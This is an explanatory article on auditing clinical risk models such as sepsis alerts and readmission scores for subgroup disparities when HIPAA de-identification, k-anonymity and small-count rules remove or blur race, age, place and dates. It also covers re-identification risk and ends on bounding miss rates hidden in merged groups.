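# Auditing Clinical Risk Models for Subgroup Disparities When Privacy Rules Suppress Demographic Data

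## What a fairness audit of a clinical risk model measures

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease. Some are point scores that a nurse can add up by hand, while others are machine-learning programs that recalculate the risk every few minutes from the electronic record. Hospitals use them to warn staff that a patient may be getting worse, or to choose who gets extra help after going home.

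A clinical risk model can work well on average and still perform poorly for older patients, people from one region, or members of one racial group. A fairness audit compares the model's error rates, or other measures of performance, across groups of patients to detect such differences. The auditor therefore needs to know which group each patient belongs to. Privacy rules often require the fields with this information, such as age, address and race, to be removed or blurred before anyone outside the hospital sees the data.

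### Scores, thresholds and errors

ADNEX estimates the probability that a woman's ovarian tumor is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show how a probability becomes a decision. Doctors set a threshold, usually 10%, and a woman at or above it becomes a candidate for more extensive surgery. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one on a malignant tumor. At a threshold of t, the harm of a false alarm counts for t/(1 − t) of the benefit of a correct flag, which here is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. The threshold is a medical judgment about which error is worse, since raising it reduces unnecessary extensive operations but misses more malignant tumors.

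Not every score is a probability. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used hospital record system, gives each patient a number from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher number means a higher risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% risk. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the model in three hospitals around Boston while it ran silently, with no alerts reaching staff. They treated a score of 25 or more as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospitalizations, and the rates they report give this table:

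| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | about 3,830 |
| No alert | 399 | about 27,070 |

An audit builds the same table for each group and compares the resulting rates. The miss rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag, here 399 of 1,049, or 38%. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, here about 12%. Medical papers more often report sensitivity, which is 100% minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. It was 14.5% in Boston, or about six false alerts for each true one.

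The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are calculated by grouping patients according to their eventual outcome. Positive predictive value is the proportion of patients flagged by an alert who go on to have the predicted outcome. Van Calster and colleagues consider it more relevant at the bedside, where nobody yet knows the outcome.

For a sepsis alert, the miss rate usually deserves the most attention, because early fluids and antibiotics lower mortality and a missed patient may get them late. False alarms also do harm. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see many false alarms start to ignore real ones.

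When places in follow-up programs are scarce, false alarms and positive predictive value matter more for a readmission score than for a sepsis model. The LACE index, for example, gives patients points at discharge for things like a long stay or recent emergency visits, and 10 points or more marks a high risk of an unplanned return within 30 days. A missed patient loses the chance of a follow-up program, while a false alarm gives a place to someone who would not have been readmitted anyway.

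*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) applied LACE to 8.7 million discharges in Florida. The miss rate was 71% for White patients and 60% for Black patients, but the false-alarm rate was 12% for White patients and 18% for Black patients. The miss rates suggest that White patients lost more chances of help. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding from the false-alarm rates that Black patients took up more places they did not need. Black patients in these data had more chronic illness, and some of the "false alarms" may have been people who needed a hospital and never got to one.

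### What counts as the outcome

That warning applies to the outcome column of any such table. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, as is common. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated is therefore not recorded as having sepsis, and no audit can count that patient as missed. If this happens more often in one group, that group's miss rate will look lower than it is. The definition of sepsis matters even when care is equal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model's accuracy and warning time varied substantially with the definition used.

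The figures above also depend on counting each hospitalization as one case. When Tuttle and colleagues counted individual predictions instead, positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%. Results for two groups are comparable only if the auditor uses the same unit of counting and the same threshold for both.

### Why one measure is not enough

Many published evaluations summarize a model by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It needs no threshold, and for that reason it can hide what happens at the threshold a hospital uses. The Boston results by age are a good example:

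| Age | Hospitalizations with sepsis | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 64.8% | 0.8% | 22.9% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 41.1% | 8.9% | 15.6% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 32.9% | 32.2% | 13.7% | 0.75 |

The model's AUC is highest in the youngest patients, yet it misses almost two thirds of their sepsis cases. It ranks patients within that age group well, but most of their scores, including those of patients about to develop sepsis, are below 25.

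A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens: of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 have the outcome. Calibration by group requires this to hold in every group. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, write it as E[Y | ŝ, Z = z] = ŝ for every z, where Y is the outcome (1 or 0), ŝ the predicted risk and Z the patient's group. Calibration by group matters whenever people act on the predicted risk itself. If predicted risks are too low in one group, its members must be sicker than others to reach the same threshold.

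These measures can conflict for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose a model misses 10% of patients who have the outcome and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't, in each of two groups of 1,000. In the first group, 100 patients have the outcome, so the model makes 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, and positive predictive value is 50%. In the second group, only 50 have the outcome, so it makes 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, and positive predictive value is 32%. The error rates are identical, but a flagged patient in the first group is more likely to have the outcome. Equalizing positive predictive value would require the auditor to accept unequal error rates. Neher and Wolfson conclude that the choice of measure has to follow from the clinical use.

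Researchers differ on how to report the result. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on reproducible subgroup audits, includes a single figure, the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, reviewed 63 fairness measures and advise against merging the two because it hides which error differs. They prefer showing the separate rates side by side, with a calibration plot for each group. Their advice is better for clinical purposes because a ten-point gap in missed sepsis and a ten-point gap in needless alerts call for different remedies.

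### An example with 1,000 patients

Take 1,000 patients who all have the outcome, 800 in group A and 200 in group B.

| Group | Patients with the outcome | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| B | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Both | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

The disparity, which is the difference in error rate between the two groups, is 20 percentage points. The overall rate of 14% is much closer to A's because four fifths of the patients are in A. An auditor without group labels sees only the bottom row, which would be the same if the model missed 14% of each group.

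Patients without the outcome do not affect this calculation, however many there are. *KAISEN* therefore treats the number of patients with the outcome in the smaller group as the sample size that matters for comparing true-positive rates. With 200 such patients in B, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the disparity runs from 13 to 27 points. In a study one-tenth the size, with 8 misses among 80 such patients in A and 6 among 20 in B, the rates are the same, but the interval runs from about −1 to 41 points, so the auditor cannot rule out equality.

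*P-WIN deployment* reports that an alert for critical deterioration in a pediatric intensive care unit had a sensitivity of 83% for White patients and 57% for Black patients (P = 0.07). The paper describes the model as fair across subgroups. But a 26-point gap that narrowly misses statistical significance is weak evidence of fairness, and mostly means there were too few events to tell whether sensitivity differs between the groups.

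### Group labels and model inputs

A field such as race or age can be a group label, which the auditor uses to sort patients into groups, or an input to the model's calculation. Some fields are both, and a model's developers can remove such a field from one use and keep it in the other.

UTICalc estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in young children with fever. Its 2018 version used five facts about the child, including race (Black or not), and recommended a urine sample by catheter at a risk of 2% or more. The 2022 version replaced race with the duration of the fever and any history of such infections. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) found that the revision had brought the true-positive rates of Black and nonblack children closer together. They could establish this only because they still had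 each child's race, which the new model no longer used.

They also found that equalizing error rates hardly changed the expected value of the resulting care. Their two estimates were 0.9504 and 0.9499, even though the revision newly recommended a catheter for 27 of 112 Black children and withdrew the recommendation for 35 of 180 nonblack children. Those estimates rest on dollar costs and a simplified sequence of decisions, so they do not prove that the change made no difference to the children. They do show that auditing a model's errors is not enough to measure its effect on health.

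Without a group label, an audit cannot show whether a model harms that group more than others. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a heart-risk model built on Jordanian health records that contain neither ethnicity nor socioeconomic status. Its developers could compare only women and men. They found a miss rate of 24% in women and 10% in men, and a false-alarm rate of 20% in women and 51% in men. The audit could not have detected differences of that size between ethnic groups, if there were any.

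A missing input can change a model's predictions, and therefore the measured disparity, if the auditor has to rerun or rebuild the model. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a study of data access for outside auditors, distinguishes this case from one in which the data release already contains the predictions the model made at the time. The auditor then needs only those predictions, the outcomes and the group labels, so removing input fields does not affect the audit.

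Suppose that the groups in the 1,000-patient example are racial and that age is an input to the model. An auditor who has the original predictions finds a disparity of exactly 20 points without seeing anyone's age. If the original predictions are missing, the auditor has to rerun the model with a substitute for age. The rerun might miss 100 patients in A (12.5%) and 50 in B (25%). The audit would then report a disparity of 12.5 points, but that figure would describe the model run on substitute ages, which no hospital ever used.

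So the original predictions are worth asking for. A record of which patients triggered an alert is enough for miss rates and false-alarm rates, but checking calibration requires the predicted risks.

### Why leaving race out does not make errors equal

A model can miss patients of one race more often than patients of another even if, as developers sometimes point out, it does not use race as an input. This can happen in at least two ways.

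Groups may still differ in the inputs that remain after race is removed from a model. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained a model on emergency visits to a Boston hospital, using vital signs, age and the patient's main complaint but not race. It missed 35% of the White patients whom doctors admitted, 47% of the Black patients and 51% of the Hispanic patients. Adding race to the model widened the gap. Doctors had admitted 43% of White patients in the data and 25% of Hispanic patients. If the remaining inputs carry part of that difference, Hispanic patients will tend to get lower scores, and more of those who need a bed will fall below a common threshold. Because the model was trained to predict doctors' decisions, a "miss" means its prediction differed from what doctors did, which doesn't prove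 unmet need.

The same inputs may also indicate different levels of risk in different groups. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) reports that a diabetes model without race underestimated risk for racial minorities, and that adding inputs such as family history did not correct this. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes how, because of this error, some patients at elevated risk are not recommended for screening, while some at low risk are. The harm may be modest, because most patients who receive the wrong recommendation are close to the screening threshold, where screening brings them little gain or loss.

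Removing race narrowed a gap in UTICalc, adding it widened one in the Boston admission model, and including it improved calibration for diabetes. No general rule predicts how race will affect the next model, so someone has to sort that model's patients by race and compare the results.

### Four ways a field can disappear or degrade

Data holders have several ways to protect patients' identities, and each interferes with an audit differently.

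Removal means deleting a whole field. For example, a hospital might delete the race column from its sepsis records before giving them to an outside auditor. The auditor would still have the alerts and outcomes but could not compare them by race.

Collapsing means merging fine categories into broader ones. The Boston emergency data had 33 entries for race and ethnicity, and Licoppe and colleagues reduced them to five by keeping the first word of each. They did this for consistency rather than privacy, but either way an audit can compare only the five broad groups and can't detect disparities within them.

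Small-cell suppression means withholding a count from a table because it covers very few people. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 7 of the 1,850 encounters with sepsis fell into the race category "other". A rule against publishing counts below ten would remove that 7, but anyone could recover it by subtracting the remaining categories from 1,850. The publisher would also have to withhold either the total or a second category's count, and that second category may be a group large enough to audit.

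Jitter means adding random noise to a value such as an age, a date or a location. A 33-year-old whose recorded age becomes 35 moves out of the youngest band in the sepsis table above, and the model's hit or miss for that patient is counted in another band. Noise in dates can also change the recorded outcome. If a data holder shifts discharge and readmission dates independently by a few days, a patient who came back on day 29 may appear to have come back on day 32 and no longer count as a 30-day readmission. Shifting all of one patient's dates by the same amount avoids this, because it preserves the intervals between them.

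## What health data releases remove, and the evidence for removing it

Much of the detail missing from American health data is removed because of the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule applies to health care providers, insurers and the companies that process their claims. Once a hospital has de-identified its records by either of two methods, the rule no longer restricts who may use them. The hospital can remove a fixed list of identifiers, which is the Safe Harbor method, or have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

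### What Safe Harbor removes

The Safe Harbor list has 18 items and appears in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* on the eCFR, the federal government's online copy of the rule. The items apply to the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Most, such as telephone numbers, record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs, are of little use for comparing groups. The items that can hinder an auditor are those on age, place and dates.

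A hospital may release exact ages up to 89 but must combine all higher ages into a single category of 90 or older. The US health department (HHS), which enforces the rule, gives an example in *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012): for a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010, the year of birth must be reported as "on or before 1920". This rule would not affect an audit of the Boston sepsis model by the age bands used above, because everyone over 89 is in the oldest band.

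The rule on place is stricter. The hospital must remove every geographic unit smaller than a state, including the city and the county. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, and must otherwise change them to 000. In the 2000 census, 17 three-digit areas had 20,000 people or fewer. An auditor can therefore compare large parts of a state but not neighborhoods.

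The release may keep only the year of each date. A patient who left the hospital on January 5 and came back on January 29 appears as two stays in the same year, so an auditor of a readmission score can't tell whether the return fell within 30 days. The hospital can solve this by calculating 30-day readmission before release and adding it as a yes-or-no column, which contains no date. It can also share a "limited data set", which keeps full dates, cities and ZIP codes, with a recipient who signs a data use agreement.

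The list does not include race, ethnicity, sex, insurance, language or marital status. The last item on the list covers any other unique number, characteristic or code, and HHS gives the occupation "current President of State University" as an example. A race that thousands of patients share is not unique. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone, but HHS reads this narrowly. Having heard of re-identification studies, for example, does not count.

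The Safe Harbor list doesn't require removing race, so a hospital that has deleted the race column must have done so for another reason, such as an expert's determination, its own policy or a rule about small counts. An auditor should ask which reason applies, because a hospital can change its own policy more easily than a federal rule.

Safe Harbor removes surnames and addresses, which auditors often use to estimate race when nobody has recorded it. If a release also lacks race, its recipient cannot make this estimate, so the hospital would have to make it before removing the names.

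### How an expert's decision can remove race or sex

Under the expert method, an expert has to find that the risk is very small that the expected recipient could identify a patient, and has to document the analysis. The method has no list of fields to remove and no numerical limit on risk. HHS does not require the expert to hold any particular degree. It suggests considering how stable a fact about a patient is, how widely it is available under the patient's name, and how well it distinguishes one patient from another. Birth date and sex are stable and appear in public registers, while a blood glucose reading changes from test to test and is rarely available outside the clinic. An expert who follows this advice will look first at demographic fields, which are the ones an audit needs.

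Members of small groups are also easier to single out. In an example from HHS, an expert may find that Asian men born in January 1915 are unique in a certain ZIP code, while white women born in March 1972 are never unique in another.

Experts often use a standard called k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others on the fields that a recipient could use to identify someone. HHS shows how this works for k = 2, with four invented patients:

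| Original age, sex and ZIP code | Released age, sex and ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 15, male, 00000 | Under 30, blank, 0000* | Diabetes |
| 21, female, 00001 | Under 30, blank, 0000* | Influenza |
| 36, male, 10000 | Over 30, blank, 1000* | Broken arm |
| 91, female, 10001 | Over 30, blank, 1000* | Acid reflux |

Each released record now matches one other, but the table no longer includes sex, so nobody could use it to audit a model by sex. Grouping the two men together and the two women together would have kept sex but removed more detail on age and place. An expert who knows that the data are for an audit by sex can choose that version.

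HHS also allows an expert to approve several versions of the same data if a recipient can't merge them to identify a patient. In HHS's example, one file has detailed locations and broad age ranges, and the other has exact ages and broad locations. A hospital could use the same approach to give an auditor race, predictions and outcomes while withholding most of the medical record.

### Small counts in published tables

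HHS does not set a value of k, but many federal and state agencies set their own minimum for the counts they publish. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services does not let researchers who use its data publish a count from 1 to 10, or a percentage that would let a reader calculate such a count.

An audit depends on the counts of missed and flagged patients in each group. In the 1,000-patient example above, the smaller group had 60 missed and 140 flagged patients, so an auditor could publish both counts. In the study one-tenth the size, the two groups had 8 and 6 missed patients, so the auditor would have to withhold both miss rates.

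A model's good performance can also trigger the rule. The Boston sepsis model missed 35 of the 54 patients under 34 who had sepsis and flagged 19. The rule would allow both counts because they are above 10, but if a model missed only 5 of the 54, its result would be withheld. At a miss rate of 10%, a group needs at least 110 patients with the outcome before the number missed reaches 11. In small groups, a minimum of 11 therefore tends to hide very low and very high miss rates but not moderate ones.

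### Two hospital databases compared

Researchers who build and test clinical risk models often use MIMIC-IV or the eICU Collaborative Research Database. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the records of 364,627 emergency and intensive care patients at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2022. eICU covers about 200,000 intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

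| Field | Safe Harbor rule | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Exact to 89, then one category | Exact to 89, then recorded as 91 | Exact to 89, then "> 89" |
| Sex | Not on the list | Kept | Kept |
| Race and ethnicity | Not on the list | Kept | Kept, in a few broad categories |
| Place | State, and usually three ZIP digits | One hospital, no home address | Region of the country |
| Dates | Year only | Shifted, with the true period known to within three years | Minutes before or after admission to intensive care, and the year of discharge |

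Both databases keep race and sex. Brown University's documentation states that the MIMIC datasets meet the Safe Harbor requirements, which shows that a hospital can comply and still release race.

MIMIC-IV shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, so an auditor can still identify a readmission within 30 days. But the shift differs for each patient, and the auditor can place a patient's care only within a three-year period such as 2020 to 2022. An audit therefore could not show that a model began to miss more patients in one group during the first months of the pandemic.

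Johnson and colleagues also removed dates of death more than a year after a patient's last discharge. A patient who died after 14 months looks the same as one who is still alive, so auditors can use the database to check one-year mortality predictions but not five-year ones. Auditors can't identify some groups because the database has no field for them. MIMIC's *patients table* defines the gender field as genotypical sex, so an auditor can't use it to compare transgender patients with others.

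Other medical datasets vary more in the demographic fields they include. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, list the fields in seven of them. PTB-XL, a collection of electrocardiograms, has age and sex but not race. The only demographic field in Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of skin images, is skin type, which people without expert training judged from the images. CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford, has race in a separate file that researchers can link by patient number. Whether an audit by race is possible depends largely on what each data holder recorded and chose to release.

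### How few facts make a patient unique

One reason to remove these fields is that they easily single people out. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney obtained hospital records that a Massachusetts agency had released without names. She also bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the governor lived. Six people on the list shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code, which allowed her to find his hospital records.

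*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used census counts to estimate that 87% of Americans are unique by date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. HHS gives a more cautious figure of over 50%. With only year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code, which Safe Harbor allows, the figure falls to about 0.04%, or one person in 2,500. This is strong evidence that coarser dates and places protect people. However, the 0.04% figure does not account for race or anything else in a medical record.

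The risk of re-identification rises again quickly as more fields are included in a release. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, tested the common defense that a sample can't identify anyone because somebody outside it may have the same characteristics. They built a statistical model of how characteristics combine in a population and used it to estimate the chance that a match is correct. They estimated that with 15 demographic attributes, a match would be correct for 99.98% of Americans, even in a very incomplete dataset.

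Medical and administrative fields have the same effect. Im and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the tradeoff between data privacy and utility with a clinical data analysis use case*, studied 1,155 seriously ill patients whom other facilities had transferred to an emergency department in Seoul. They counted how many patients each combination of fields singled out:

| Fields | Patients singled out |
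|---|---|
| Sex | 0% |
| Age | 0.5% |
| Main diagnosis | 17.8% |
| Sending hospital | 27.7% |
| Sex and sending hospital | 38.1% |
| Sex, age and diagnosis | 83.7% |
| Age and sending hospital | 88.4% |
| Age, sending hospital and diagnosis | 98.7% |
| Age, sending hospital, diagnosis and sex | 98.7% |

Sex identifies nobody by itself and adds nothing once the other three fields are known. When only some of those fields are known, it can matter a good deal, raising the figure for the sending hospital by about ten points. Whether a group label is safe to release therefore depends on what else is in the file.

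### Being unique and being identified

A patient who is unique in a dataset may not be unique in the population. HHS gives the example of a dataset with one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. If somebody knows a 25-year-old man there, the chance that the record is his is only one in five. The Seoul figures likewise measure uniqueness among 1,155 patients, many of whom would share the same characteristics with someone else in the city.

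Even a patient whose record is unique in the population stays anonymous until somebody connects the record to a name. According to HHS guidance, this takes a source that lists names alongside some of the same facts, such as a voter register, and a way to match the two. Access to these sources varies. At the time of the guidance, North Carolina gave its voter register away, while Wisconsin charged more than $15,000. Blood pressure readings may also be unique to a patient, but few people have a list of them with names attached.

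*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks. The attackers re-identified an average of 26% of records across all the attacks and 34% in those on health data. These averages are very uncertain because most of the studies were small. More importantly, the data holder had followed an existing de-identification standard in only two of the 14 attacks. One of those two involved health records, and the attackers correctly identified 2 patients out of about 15,000.

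This is the best evidence that proper de-identification works, but it is one attack from before 2011. Malicious attackers do not publish their results, and far more personal data is for sale now. HHS notes that some experts give their determinations an expiry date for this reason, and says only that the remaining risk is very small, not zero. The 87% and 99.98% figures are estimates of what someone could do if they already had the right facts with names attached, whereas 2 in 15,000 is what one team achieved with the sources it could get. A hospital should consider both, and in particular what data the auditor could obtain.

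### What anonymization did to the Seoul data

Im and colleagues then anonymized their data in 19 ways. They required each record to match at least two others and added two further conditions. The first, l-diversity, requires each set of matching records to contain a variety of values for a sensitive field, because three matching records with the same diagnosis would still reveal that diagnosis. The second, t-closeness, requires the distribution of the sensitive field in each set to stay close to its distribution in the whole dataset.

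A strict t-closeness condition can blur the differences in outcome that an auditor wants to examine. If the outcome is the sensitive field and race is one of the matching fields, t-closeness limits how far the outcome rate in any set of matching records may differ from the average. The limit in Seoul was loose, at 0.5, which for a yes-or-no outcome permits a difference of 50 percentage points. In several comparisons, adding t-closeness did not change the released data.

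When the researchers protected sex, age, diagnosis and sending hospital together, and replaced exact ages with 30-year bands, only 396 of the 1,155 records remained. Two other versions kept all 1,155 records but only nine of the 13 variables needed to predict a long stay. When the researchers treated only sex and age as identifying, they kept 1,113 records and all 13 variables. Anonymization lowered the estimated risk of re-identification from 13.5% to 1.4% in that version, and from 99.3% to 7.6% in the version with 396 records.

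This helps an auditor who has the model's original predictions and doesn't need the sending hospital or the full diagnosis. Leaving out those two fields reduces the risk with less loss of useful detail than blurring every field in a complete record.

The Seoul study also shows why an auditor should ask how the data holder treated each label. The researchers replaced each patient's sex with the more common sex in that patient's set of matching records, so a woman in a set with two men became a man in the released file. Because the column was complete, an auditor would have no sign that anything was wrong. In the version with 1,113 records, sex was the only variable whose estimated effect on length of stay differed notably from the original, although the effect was not statistically significant in either dataset.

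For 17 of the 19 versions, the AUC of the prediction model did not differ significantly from the original. But the researchers did not compare error rates between groups, and a model can still rank patients well when some entries in the sex column are wrong.

*The Costs of Anonymization*, another case study with clinical data, limited the chance of identifying any record to 50%, then 9.09%, and then 3.03%, which correspond to sets of 2, 11 and 33 matching records. Going from 2 to 11 removed relatively little detail for the privacy gained, but going from 11 to 33 removed more. Data holders who insist on very large sets may be giving up a lot of detail for a small reduction in risk. The loss could be greater still for a small racial group, because a group with fewer than 33 members can't form a set of 33 on its own.

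### Attacks on the models themselves

An attacker may be able to learn about patients from a model alone, without the released data. Models tend to make slightly more confident predictions for patients whose records they were trained on, and a membership inference attack uses this to work out whether a particular person was in the training data. Revealing this can be harmless if the training data came from a general population, but if it came only from cancer patients, it reveals that the person had cancer.

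Knolle and colleagues measured this risk for individual patients. For each of their seven datasets they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the other 100 or so, and the researchers could compare how confident the two sets of models were about it. They calculated the attack's success for each record as

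AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of confidence (on a log-odds scale) in models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models not trained on it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the result is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92, which means a model trained on the record would be more confident than one that wasn't about 92% of the time.

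On average across patients, the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they were almost always right. The number of such patients rose steeply with model size. On the skin images, the attacks reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for no patients with the smallest model, but for about one in ten with the largest.

The researchers then examined the most exposed 1% of records. In emergency records from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data, Black patients' share of this top 1% was 31% higher than their share of the whole dataset. This means that about 1.3% of Black patients' records were among the most exposed, compared with 1% of all records. The share was 126% higher for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and 18% higher for cancer patients. Small groups were often the most exposed, probably because a model has fewer similar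 patients to learn from and fits unusual records more closely, but the correlation between a group's size and its excess risk was only weak to moderate.

The harm from this is open to dispute, because the attacker must already know a good deal about the patient. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who has studied the same problem in models trained on health records, told MIT News that there is very little risk if an attacker must first know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) likewise concludes that detecting membership is not a privacy risk by itself, especially if the model learned from de-identified data. Knolle and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that some emergency patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.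 A relative or colleague might know the first three but would be unlikely to know the vital signs.

These results are a reason to restrict access to some models, or to train them with differential privacy, which limits how much any one patient's data can affect the model. They are a weaker reason to withhold race from auditors, because the attack works on the model's predictions and removing race from the auditor's file does not stop it. Privacy audits, like fairness audits, also need group labels to compare outcomes across groups. Knolle and colleagues could not have found that Black and Medicaid patients face a higher risk without data on race and insurance.

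### Harm to groups, and the harm of having no data

The risks described so far are to individuals, but demographic data can also harm a whole group without identifying anyone in it. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by city block, and the army used them to plan their removal to camps. The tables had no names, and k-anonymity would not have prevented the army from using them this way.

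In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe the general risks of collecting sensitive data in the name of fairness. Institutions may later use the data in ways that people did not expect. Collection can also expand surveillance of groups that are already closely watched, force people into categories that do not fit them, and leave the institution to decide what counts as unfair. Andrus and Villeneuve do not reject all collection, but they want these issues settled before it begins.

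Seastedt and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, argue for sharing more data. They hold that no anonymization is perfect, but that restricting public databases for this reason deprives patients of too much medical progress. The loss is greatest for people the databases already leave out, particularly in poorer countries, because developers will keep building tools around the patients whose data they have.

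Andrus and Villeneuve mainly address whether to collect demographic data and who controls it, while Seastedt and colleagues address whether to share data that already exist. Most US hospitals already record race. If a hospital removes it from the auditor's copy, the hospital can still misuse it, and patients lose an outside check on the model. The danger of misuse is therefore a better argument for limiting what recipients may do with the data, and for giving the groups concerned a say, than for deleting the field. It is a stronger argument against publishing the data openly, because nobody can then control how they are used.

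Deleting race labels from medical images is also less effective than it seems. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that deep-learning models can predict a patient's self-reported race from the image, even when the signal they use is hard to locate. Someone misusing an X-ray collection could therefore recover race with some accuracy after the data holder has removed the label.

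### What patients think

Patients seem to favor sharing in general. Johnson and colleagues report that patients in studies agree almost uniformly that doctors and researchers should use de-identified data to improve medical practice. In *Clinical Trial Participants' Views of the Risks and Benefits of Data Sharing*, Mello, Lieou and Goodman (2018) surveyed 771 participants in US trials. Of these, 93% were very or somewhat likely to let university scientists use their data, and 82% would probably let companies do so. But people who volunteer for a trial are likely to be more willing than most to share their data.

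Views on race data are more mixed. *Patients' attitudes toward health care providers collecting information about their race and ethnicity* (Baker and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 220 patients at a general medicine practice. About 80% agreed that providers should collect this information, but 58% worried that somebody could use it to discriminate against patients, and 28% were markedly uncomfortable about giving their own race to a clerk. The survey is small and two decades old, and it asked about collection by a patient's own provider, not about release to outsiders. The researchers also tested several explanations for collecting the data. Saying that the provider would use it to monitor the quality of care increased patients' comfort more than saying that the law required it.

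## What a collapsed group can hide

When a data holder merges two groups, the merged group's miss rate is the average of the two original rates, weighted by the number of patients with the outcome in each group. In the 1,000-patient example, group A has four fifths of those patients and group B has one fifth, so the merged rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. An auditor who receives only the 14% can't recover the two rates, but can work out how high or low each could be.

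### The limits on a hidden rate

Let m be the merged miss rate and s the hidden group's share of the patients with the outcome. Let h be the hidden group's own miss rate and r the miss rate of everyone else in the merged group. Then

m = s·h + (1 − s)·r, and so h = (m − (1 − s)·r) / s

The auditor does not know r, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting r to 1 gives the lowest possible h, and setting it to 0 gives the highest. Since h must also lie between 0 and 1,

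max(0, (m − (1 − s)) / s) ≤ h ≤ min(1, m / s)

Suppose the auditor knows that 20% of the 1,000 patients belong to B and that the model missed 14% of the 1,000. If all 140 missed patients were in B, its miss rate would be 140 out of 200, or 70%, and A's would be 0. If none were in B, its miss rate would be 0 and A's would be 140 out of 800, or 17.5%. The disparity (B minus A) could be anything from −17.5 to +70 points, so the auditor can't tell which group the model serves worse.

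The range narrows when the hidden group makes up most of the merged group:

| Hidden group's patients with the outcome, out of 1,000 | Lowest possible miss rate | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 100% |
| 200 | 0% | 70% |
| 500 | 0% | 28% |
| 800 | 0% | 17.5% |
| 950 | 9.5% | 14.7% |

In the last row, the other 50 patients can account for at most 50 of the 140 misses, so the model must have missed at least 90 of the 950. In the first row, the hidden group is so small that it could have any miss rate from 0% to 100% without contradicting the merged rate. This happens whenever s is no larger than the smaller of m and 1 − m.

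Adding more patients to the merged data does not narrow these limits, because every value between them fits the merged figures equally well. To narrow them, the auditor needs more information about who belongs to which group. Proxies such as surnames can supply some of it, as the next section explains.

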